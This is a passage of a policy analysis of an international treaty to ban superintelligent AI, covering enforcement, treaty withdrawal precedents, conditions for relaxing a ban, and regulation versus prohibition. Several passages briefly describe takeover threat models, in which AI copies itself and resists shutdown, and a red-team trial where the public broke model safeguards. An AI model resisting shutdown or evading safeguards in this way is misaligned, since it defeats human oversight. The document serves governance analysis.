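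*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed for these reasons, but argues that control of superintelligence could work even if the balance between openness and secrecy is imperfect. This is plausible if governments come to believe that a secretly built superintelligence would endanger its builder, because they would then have less reason to cheat.

### Responding to a breach

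Under the draft, an accused party must first acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can then order extra monitoring, demand the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, parties may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

These steps have to be fast because, as Daley argues, detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model gives no useful warning. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft's limit in three days, before the deadline for an explanation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same chips would take more than nine months, so the draft's low limit gives governments more time to act before a violation becomes catastrophic.

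### Hold-outs and the use of force

The draft relies first on trade restrictions against countries that stay outside. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and could also stop renting them computing power. A country that joined could keep its chips and continue to buy more. These restrictions would put heavy pressure on a country that imports all its chips, but much less on one that can make its own.

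*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no government that understood the danger would want to stay out, because superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else. The argument depends on that premise, which many governments do not accept. The page concedes that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of extinction might take the gamble. It proposes that the major powers make clear that they would use force. Barnett adds that leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI projects would probably want to stop other people's too.

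Using force raises serious legal problems. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but the Charter describes that right as a response to an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. The parties' promise not to retaliate against a justified strike would not bind a state that refused to join.

Force could also start a much larger war. The draft's precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the air strikes on Iran in 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Similar attacks on China or the United States would risk the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

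Governments could also attack by mistake, as the search for Iraqi weapons shows. The draft lets a single party act on "credible evidence", and the council would review the attack only afterwards. The United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself. Even a strike on the right data centre might come too late, since copies of the model could be stored elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments might use force against a dangerous project regardless of the treaty's terms, so it is better to state the conditions for doing so openly. Their draft requires an attacker to explain its purpose publicly, to stop once the threat has ended and not to annex territory. Clear warnings might prevent some miscalculations, but they might also lead countries outside the agreement to hide their data centres more carefully.

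### What a regulatory agreement would already build

Barnett argues that governments need largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI as to halt it. In each case they must know where the chips are and what they are used for, and their rivals must be able to verify this. If this is right, a regulatory agreement would create much of the infrastructure that a later ban would need.

The claim holds for an agreement that licenses large training runs and sends inspectors to check them but not, as Barnett acknowledges, for one that relies on companies' own safety reports or on lawsuits after an accident. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts duties on developers without creating an international register of chips. Countries that signed a treaty on that model would still have to build most of the monitoring system for a later ban.

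How much monitoring a ban needs depends heavily on its threshold. At the speed used in the table above, a developer would need about 80,000 H100s to finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, 8,000 for 10²⁶ and 80 for 10²⁴. Intelligence services can probably already find most clusters large enough for the first two. To enforce a ban at 10²⁴, inspectors would have to find clusters a hundred times smaller than under a licensing rule at 10²⁶. A ban at 10²⁷ would take less searching than that licensing rule. Governments could therefore turn licensing into a ban at the same threshold with much the same equipment, but would need far more of it if they also lowered the threshold.

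The equipment would also have to work better, because a ban makes cheating more valuable. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few secret weapons matter most when nobody else has any. George Shultz argued that a total ban on missiles was easier to police. Both arguments can be true, because a ban makes a violation easier to recognise but also more rewarding to hide. Similarly, a secret frontier model would give its owner a much larger advantage if everyone else had stopped training.

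Limits on research are the largest addition. A licensing agreement could leave research unrestricted, but Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would need some restrictions. The Scher draft would restrict research on more efficient training, faster AI chips and training spread across many sites. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

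Scher calls monitoring AI research one of the plan's weak points. The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. Tracking people will also become less useful as AI does more of the research.

Such limits would face legal challenges in some countries. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and the courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse the power to track researchers, though they consider uncontrolled superintelligence a greater threat to freedom.

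### How governments could lose the option

Barnett divides the developments that could end governments' ability to restrain AI into four groups, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | – | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Ways to defeat chip monitoring |
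| Strength of the compute threshold | Algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and models that gain ability by running for longer | Training spread across many small sites; failed research limits | – |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive without human help | – | – |
| Politics | – | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

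Everything in the "almost impossible" column is knowledge or software, which nobody can reliably take back once people have copied it. By contrast, chips eventually wear out, and a government that refuses inspections can change its mind. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett is not entirely consistent about them. In the table, Barnett rates the loss of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but warns in the text that their spread might be effectively irreversible.

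A trained model is hard to control because training creates copies of it. Developers run many instances of the model on different chips and save versions of it during training. Even perfect training records would not prove that nobody had extracted the weights, and the developer would be in the best position to extract them. If the model were dangerous, inspectors would have to indefinitely monitor both the developer and every small cluster that could run it.

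A dangerous model is even harder to control once it is public. If it could also copy itself to new computers and resist shutdown, governments might have to consider drastic measures. Barnett cites a report from RAND, an American research institute, on disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet. RAND doubts that even these measures would be enough.

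Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments could start tracking chips now, keep chip-making concentrated in a few countries, pay for research on monitoring and require companies to report dangerous capabilities. None of these measures would stop anyone from training a model, and the first two would be hard to take later if chips and factories had already spread.

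These measures could have side effects. Barnett suggests encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, which would keep the hardware in a few large sites. This would also bring more business to the large cloud companies, some of which develop frontier AI and might use their influence against a ban. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips before it begins. Stockpiling would be harder to hide if a register already existed, which is a good reason to set one up before talks on a ban begin.

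## Exit, review and relaxation clauses

A government asked to stop training frontier AI would want to know how it could resume training, and how easily its rivals could. Treaties usually address this with one or more of four kinds of clause. A withdrawal clause lets one party leave. A fixed term ends the treaty on a set date unless the parties renew it. A review conference brings the parties together to consider changes, normally without obliging them to make any. A relaxation condition loosens the restriction, for example once developers have shown the technology is safe.

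### Treaties without an exit clause

If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies the rules. Article 54 lets a party leave any treaty if all the parties consent. Without that consent, Article 56 lets a party leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the party must give at least twelve months' notice.

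Lawyers still argue about which treaties, by their nature, imply a right to withdraw. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) traces the Vienna Convention's vague wording on this point to a dispute among its drafters. Humphrey Waldock, one of the drafters, proposed that states could leave treaties on trade or technical cooperation, but that disarmament treaties would bind them indefinitely. His proposal divided the drafters, who settled on the present text. A government that wanted to leave an AI treaty could therefore call it a technical cooperation treaty, and the other parties could object that it was a disarmament treaty.

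Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. A party may rely on it only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. Finke thinks the article might apply if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members. That seems doubtful, because people drafting such agreements already worry about this, so a party could not easily claim that it was unforeseen. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) reports that legal scholars also disagree about whether the article is usable in practice.

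A rival's cheating would be a better legal ground for suspension. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party suspend its own obligations after another party's serious breach, if one such breach radically changes every party's position. A secret frontier training run would probably have that effect.

The default rules have held at least once. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave a human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General said North Korea could not leave without every other party's consent. In 2000 North Korea submitted a long-overdue report under the treaty, and seems to have accepted that it was still bound. Staying required little of it, however, and it treated a nuclear treaty very differently.

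### Three states that left

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It was to run until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for all five by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. The U.S. State Department stressed that the limits still applied and that governments had two years to negotiate. Japan denied any intention of "naval aggrandisement", and an American delegation advised against penalising it for using a legal right.

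The notice period gave the other powers time to prepare, but it did not bring Japan into a new agreement. In November 1937, less than a year after the treaty lapsed, Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. Wright (2021) links Japan's exit to the military's growing control over its government, which no notice period could have reversed.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001. In the diplomatic note, printed in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States said that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that other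 states and groups were seeking missiles and weapons of mass destruction.

The American withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called this more symbolic than substantive, because START II had never taken effect and the two presidents had signed a new arms treaty in May. The Arms Control Association suggested that Russia may have reacted mildly partly because it did not expect the United States to have a national missile defence soon. A country whose rival left an AI ban could not count on such a delay, since the rival might already have the chips it needed.

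The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has a similar clause, quoted in ESIL's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, but it requires three months' notice. The departing state must also explain its reasons to the UN Security Council. Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal* says American and Soviet drafters added this requirement so that the council could respond to a dangerous withdrawal.

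North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, amid suspicions that it was secretly extracting plutonium for weapons. It suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and claimed that it had only that one day left to wait. Most observers consider that it left on 10 April, after a full three months, according to NTI, a group that works on nuclear security. VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003) reported that Japan argued North Korea was still bound because it had not followed the procedure.

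The Security Council did not use the time. According to the Acronym Institute, China and Russia blocked even a statement. AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) reports that North Korea has since carried out six nuclear tests and probably has dozens of warheads.

In all three cases the departing government judged for itself whether its reasons were good enough, and Japan did not have to give any. Helfer notes that arms control treaties often require a departing state to explain why it is leaving, but generally let it decide whether events justify doing so.

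### Leaving without the chips

North Korea's exit from the NPT prompted proposals to make withdrawal less rewarding. In 2004 France suggested that a state leaving the treaty should return nuclear materials and equipment it had acquired from others as a member. Germany wanted to forbid withdrawal by any state already breaking the treaty.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no end date and requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must remove its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. If that state later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could still use sabotage or force against it.

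A government that had decided to race for superintelligence would be very unlikely to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons, and suggest stronger measures for parties worried about withdrawal. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working, or governments could place important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them.

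Any of these would make leaving much harder, but they would also expose a country's permitted AI services to interference from a rival. A government might accept that risk for a research cluster but not for computers that its hospitals or armed forces use every day.

### Seven ways to loosen a ban

In a July 2026 analysis, Finke asks what should lead governments to relax a ban that is working. Finke assumes that the ban limits training compute and that governments would raise the limit in steps. In this scenario, the members are the NATO states and China. Some countries outside the agreement have much less capability, but enough to matter. The members cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. They consider the danger comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s, but they also expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially.

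Finke judges each possible condition by four criteria:

- Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether governments have dealt with the danger, even when companies or campaigners try to manipulate the result.
- Verifiability is how clearly everyone can see that the condition has been met.
- Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom a state keeps to act on its own judgement.
- Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

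For governments with the beliefs described above, Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

| Condition for relaxing the ban | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
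| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and social preparation | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties write later | – | – | High | Medium |

Finke gives the last option no score for accuracy or verifiability, because both would depend on what the parties eventually wrote. The scores are one researcher's judgements and are not always consistent. For a ban with no condition, for example, Finke rates precedent as medium in the table but low in the text.

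A fixed end date for the ban is easy to check but unrelated to safety. Companies that expected the ban to lapse could spend its last years preparing for larger training runs. A single global project would remove the race between companies, but it would need extraordinary cooperation and might become more powerful than some of its members. If lifting the ban required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the ban in force by staying out.

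The medium accuracy score looks too high for incidents. One database recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to preserve the ban could cause more incidents. A few years with few incidents would mostly show that the permitted models were safe, and would be weak evidence about the larger models that governments were considering allowing.

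Only progress in preparation scores high on accuracy, and nobody has yet turned it into a usable test. Finke therefore recommends giving governments time to write one.

### Five years and four months

Under Finke's proposal, the agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing the agreement's limits. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and would then need the parties' acceptance. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The idea comes from the 1985 ozone convention, but here the limits would apply from the start and only the conditions for relaxing them would be settled later.

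Fixed terms have led to opposite results in nuclear arms control. The NPT began with a 25-year term, and its parties made it permanent in 1995. New START, which capped American and Russian long-range weapons, expired after its ten-year term and one five-year extension.

It matters a great deal whether a ban expires or continues by default. If extending Finke's agreement requires everyone's consent, a government that wants to resume training could refuse and wait for the agreement to expire. The Scher draft provides for a review conference every three years, but the ban continues unless the executive council agrees to change it. The United States or China could therefore use its veto to keep the formal ban in place, unless the other withdrew. A review date can still encourage hopes that a ban will end. Many people wrongly believe, for example, that the Antarctic mining ban expires in 2048.

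Better training methods would also loosen a fixed compute limit. If they kept improving at the historical rate of threefold a year, then after five years the limit would allow models that would take 243 times the permitted compute to train today.

Finke would let a state leave earlier, on four months' notice, on grounds similar to those in the ABM Treaty. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt frontier data centre is 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four. Four months' notice would let members resume training before the outside country was ready. This notice period would be shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

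This reasoning works for a high compute limit. Finke assumes that a run at the limit would need about as much computing as one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. At the Scher draft's much lower limit, an outsider could finish a run within days on about 10,000 H100 chips, which would fit in an existing building. Four months' notice would then be too long to keep the members ahead.

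The two proposals differ mainly over what members should do about such an outsider. Finke assumes members may be unable to stop it and so need to be free to compete. Scher and colleagues expect members to stop it, by force if necessary, and therefore want leaving to be slow and difficult. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

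### What an easy exit buys and costs

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Governments do not know how a treaty will turn out, so more of them will join and accept stricter rules if they can leave when it turns out badly. A dissatisfied government may also be more willing to announce its departure, instead of cheating in secret, if it can leave lawfully.

Parties that expect others to leave have less reason to invest in compliance. Under a training ban, a government in this position might let its companies keep research teams together and data centres ready, which would make its own exit more tempting.

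States occasionally withdraw from multilateral treaties. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004. They involved only 191 of 5,416 treaties, or 3.5%, so a few agreements lost many members. States near a common threat may leave together, as Russia's neighbours did when they recently left the landmine ban. The risk would be greater for an AI ban, because if one major developer resumed training, every other developer would have a reason to follow.

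Negotiators could also make the treaty's survival depend on its most important members. A treaty normally stays in force when some parties leave, even if fewer remain than it needed to take effect. But Helfer cites the view that if a treaty required named states to ratify it before it took effect, the departure of one of them would presumably end it. If an AI ban named the United States and China in this way, neither country would be bound while the other trained freely, but either could end the ban for every member.

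### A permanent ban or one that ends when AI is safe

Some writers think nobody should ever build certain kinds of AI. The argument for a permanent ban is strongest if one mistake could be fatal, because even a careful judgement that the danger had passed might be wrong. A permanent ban also gives companies no test to aim for and no expiry date to prepare for.

Under a permanent prohibition, governments would give up the potentially large contributions of more advanced AI to medicine or economic growth, even if researchers later learned to control it. Finke also warns that states with too little freedom under an agreement become more likely to violate it.

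The legal difference between a permanent ban and one that lasts until a condition is met is smaller than it sounds. The parties to a permanent ban could still end it by unanimous consent under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, so in practice "permanent" means that every party can veto lifting it. A condition gives the parties a standard for judging whether to lift the ban, and makes it harder for one of them to hold out for unrelated concessions.

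A permanent ban suits some definitions of prohibited AI better than others. If a treaty banned AI that could copy itself and spread without human help, the reason for the ban would apply to every system it covered. A compute limit also covers large models that might prove harmless, which is a good reason to make it conditional. Finke similarly suggests that a ban based directly on dangerous capabilities might need no relaxation condition, although there is still no reliable way to define those capabilities.

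In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably. Scher and colleagues suggest also requiring a record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

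### Whether experts could certify safety

One option Finke considers is a council of experts that would estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years of unrestricted development. Governments might reject its answer because they worried more about unemployment or would accept a larger or smaller risk. Experts also disagree widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Finke expects a survey of American and Chinese experts today to produce contradictory answers and no clear majority.

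The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether a model has been mathematically proven to obey certain safety rules, or whether researchers can completely explain its outputs by identifying the concepts it uses internally. Many developers consider such a proof unachievable for powerful AI, and researchers have not agreed on what would count as a complete explanation.

A third test would measure how well a model resists attempts to make it produce harmful material. In one trial that Finke describes, people spent a combined 3,000 hours attacking a model, and none defeated its safeguards on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated the safeguards on all ten within five days. If a council had certified the model after the first trial, the public challenge would have shown that the certification was wrong.

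The ban would make certification harder, because experts would have to use evidence from smaller models to judge ones larger than anyone could lawfully train. Under the ozone treaties, by contrast, experts could test a substitute chemical before countries came to depend on it. Governments could raise the limit in small steps and test the models at each one, as Finke envisages, but a step might still be too large.

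Experts could more reliably say that a model is unsafe than that it is safe, because one successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard fails. A treaty could therefore let the council block an increase in the compute limit but leave approval to governments, which would have to accept responsibility for the remaining risk.

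## Whether to regulate first or ban at once

Governments that agreed on how a training ban could end would still have to decide whether to start with a ban or with regulation. Many people who fear advanced AI want to regulate frontier training first and tighten the rules as evidence and inspections improve. Others want an immediate ban, because they expect a regulated industry to reach the same danger slightly later. Some critics think either approach would do more harm than good.

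### The case for regulating first

Inspectors cannot yet reliably tell what AI chips are computing, so governments that banned frontier training now would have to take much of their rivals' compliance on trust. They could first build up inspection under a milder agreement, as happened under some Cold War arms limits. Each government could also see whether the others keep small promises before making a large one.

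*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from employees of frontier AI companies, made a similar argument in July. Its 1,171 signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would let all of them slow down together.

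The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter asked for the ability to pace AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, considered this one of the letter's key choices because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to act. For the same reason, the letter is weak evidence of support for a ban, since someone who expected never to use that ability could also have signed.

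Rules can start out imperfect if people can correct them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared AI companies' early safety commitments to the first version of a software product, which its makers release and then improve. Waiting for a mature science of AI risk could take decades. But a company can revise its own policy quickly, while governments may need years to ratify a treaty amendment, so the comparison holds only for a treaty whose parties can change the important limits by vote.

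### Amodei's speed limit

The most detailed plan from inside the industry comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who also signed the employees' letter. In the September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Under the plan, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, companies would first admit outside evaluators, then companies in democracies would agree on common limits, and finally democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei expected the last step to be by far the hardest, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

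"We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on 30 November 2026, outlines American legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its main proposals:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
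- Outside evaluators would work within the companies, with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself and postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The article also says that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

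If each new model had to complete the waiting period before helping to build the next one, a 14-day wait would limit a company to at most 26 rounds a year, even if building a model took no time. A 60-day wait would allow at most six rounds and a 90-day wait four. These limits would slow development considerably if AI could otherwise build its successor in days. They would matter much less while each model still takes months to build, and older models could continue the research during the wait. The rule also doesn't limit how much each model can improve on the last. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

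Amodei does not present these rules as a step towards a ban. In the November essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Only the first reason depends on whether others stop too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether a pause that included every relevant country would be desirable. Without an answer, it is unclear whether Amodei would oppose an international ban that China had also accepted. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it could no longer build AI safely.

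The plan could still help people who want such a ban. A government with the legal power to block a training run could block all runs above a certain size, and evaluators already inside the companies could report whether those runs had stopped. But these would be national powers, so they would not reassure China about American companies unless China could see the evaluators' findings and had some reason to believe them.

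### The case for banning at once

Miotti, whose group ControlAI drafted the British bill to ban superintelligence, argues that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". On this view, delaying a company by two years would not stop it from building something uncontrollable. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another "warning shot".

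Miotti wants the United States and other strong countries to ban superintelligence at home, then seek agreements with other states one by one. The coalition would use its control over AI chips to verify these agreements and would threaten consequences for anyone who tried to build superintelligence. This plan would avoid the slow work of creating a global regulator. But it assumes the United States would be a founding member, and someone would still have to inspect the members' own data centres.

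"Nothing" is too strong if researchers can use the extra time to make AI safer. Amodei believes they can, and Miotti gives no reason why they could not. Miotti's case is stronger if nobody knows how to control superintelligence by the end of that time, because a regulator would then have to refuse the next step, which amounts to a ban. The two therefore disagree partly about how hard the safety problem is, which no treaty design can settle.

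Regulators might also approve a dangerous model because their tests missed something. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine what a model might do later. They warn that companies could continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". A licence could weaken support for a ban, since the public may assume that a licensed model is safe.

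Delay also makes a ban politically harder. Anthropic went public in November 2026 in a record-breaking stock market debut, so a ban would now hurt its new shareholders as well. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praised Amodei's essay but complained that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted left out the essay's ideas. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only if they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Chips and training methods also spread over time, which Barnett considers among the hardest changes to undo.

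Even if governments started with a ban, they would need time to negotiate it, and companies could train models freely until it took effect. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a former British minister, avoids this difficulty by proposing both an international moratorium on superintelligence and targeted regulation of the most powerful models.

Hunt argues that even the leading military powers would endanger themselves if they lost control of AI inside their armed forces. This danger is a better reason to expect agreement than the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties Hunt cites, because those treaties mostly took away weapons the major powers could do without.

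### Objections to both

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, rejected both regulation and prohibition of AI research. In October 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Financial Times that regulating research and development was "incredibly counterproductive". He thought it premature to debate threats to humanity before anyone had designed a system that could learn as well as a cat. He accused large companies of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from competition, and wanted developers to keep sharing their models openly.

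The comparison with a cat is less reassuring now. According to an Axios column reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), unreleased Claude models have found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, although the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. A system may be worse than a cat at learning about the physical world and still be dangerous on a computer network. LeCun's warning about large companies remains more convincing because it does not depend on what AI can do.

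David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, makes the same charge. In August he complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. When Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a slower pace in September, Sacks replied "go ahead". In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that their companies were the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. He argued that customers and the threat of lawsuits already punish companies whose products behave unpredictably, and accused the two companies of wanting to form a cartel. He also thought China was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

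Sacks is right that a company can postpone its own model without a law, as Anthropic has since done. But more than two companies are at the frontier. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November, so a company that waits may fall behind. If the companies agreed to slow down together, they might break competition law. Altman said in July that any slowdown should not feel like regulatory capture or collusion, according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). Lawsuits could deter many ordinary harms, but no company could pay the damages from a global catastrophe.

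Sacks objected to Amodei's November plan because makers of small, specialised models could not absorb its fixed costs as large companies could. A high compute threshold would meet much of this objection by exempting those models. It would not address capable models that people can download and modify, which also worry many safety advocates.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, asked who would control the officials with the power to shut AI down. The question applies at least as much to a ban, especially one that allows exceptions, because whoever grants an exception could create a monopoly on frontier training.

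*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the assumption that governments must prepare for superintelligence. It expects AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did, and warns that if this is right, drastic measures would make things "much worse". It recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient to accidents and attacks. Some of this would be worth doing under any policy, but resilience helps only if society survives the first serious failure, and supporters of a ban doubt that it would.

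### Starting with a few states or with many

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often keep their treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. If so, governments' compliance with a mild AI agreement would be little evidence of whether they would obey a ban. It could build trust in the inspectors, who would have had real work to do, but much less trust in a rival's willingness to make sacrifices.

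In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom questioned the common advice to admit as many states as possible at the start and deepen their commitments later. They argued that a small group of committed states can often achieve more by agreeing on strict rules first and admitting others as they become willing to accept those rules.

The order in which states join an agreement can affect how strict its rules are. In an invented example, five states prefer rules with a strictness of 9, 8, 7, 3 and 2 on a scale of ten, and members can change the rules only if they all agree. If all five start together from no rules, the least willing state stops them at 2. If the three strictest start alone, they can reach 7. When the other two later join for some benefit of membership, the rules stay at 7, because the founders can veto any weakening.

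The founding members of an AI agreement would need to include the United States, China or the countries that supply the most advanced chips, because strict rules among states without frontier developers would restrain very little.

Framework conventions usually begin the other way, with many members and few obligations. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas examine this model for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024). The model is attractive because governments can join while they still disagree about limits. The ozone convention led to binding limits in about two and a half years. The climate convention of 1992 took five years to produce the Kyoto Protocol, which in Barrett's view failed to secure deep cuts in emissions. Governments could use a framework convention to negotiate a ban, but they would need some other reason to agree to one.

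Some AI proposals put a ban into the first agreement instead of leaving it for a later protocol. Scholefield and colleagues describe a framework convention, proposed by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, under which only an international laboratory could develop AI above a "tolerable" level of risk. Nobody could develop AI above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. Under a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, only a joint laboratory could train models using more than 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train models using more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Leading developers had passed that upper limit by 2025, so a ban on the next step would by then have become a ban on existing practice.

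Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Regulation could therefore become a moratorium without a new treaty. The proposal's weakness is that the institutes would have to identify unacceptable risk using tests that Scholefield and colleagues consider immature.

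These proposals make the choice between regulating and banning less stark, because one agreement can regulate smaller training runs and ban the largest from the start. Governments would then argue mainly about how large a training run must be to be banned.

### A model with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how beliefs about risk affect the choice. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that continuing to train larger models is worth 10 to a state if all goes well and −100 if it ends in catastrophe, while a ban is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, the expected value of continuing is:

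10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*

This falls below zero when *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A state that puts the risk at 5% prefers to continue, and one that puts it at 20% prefers the ban.

A state that prefers a ban might still cheat on it. Suppose that cheating gains 20 if nobody detects it and costs 30 if somebody does. If *d* is the chance of detection, the expected value of cheating is:

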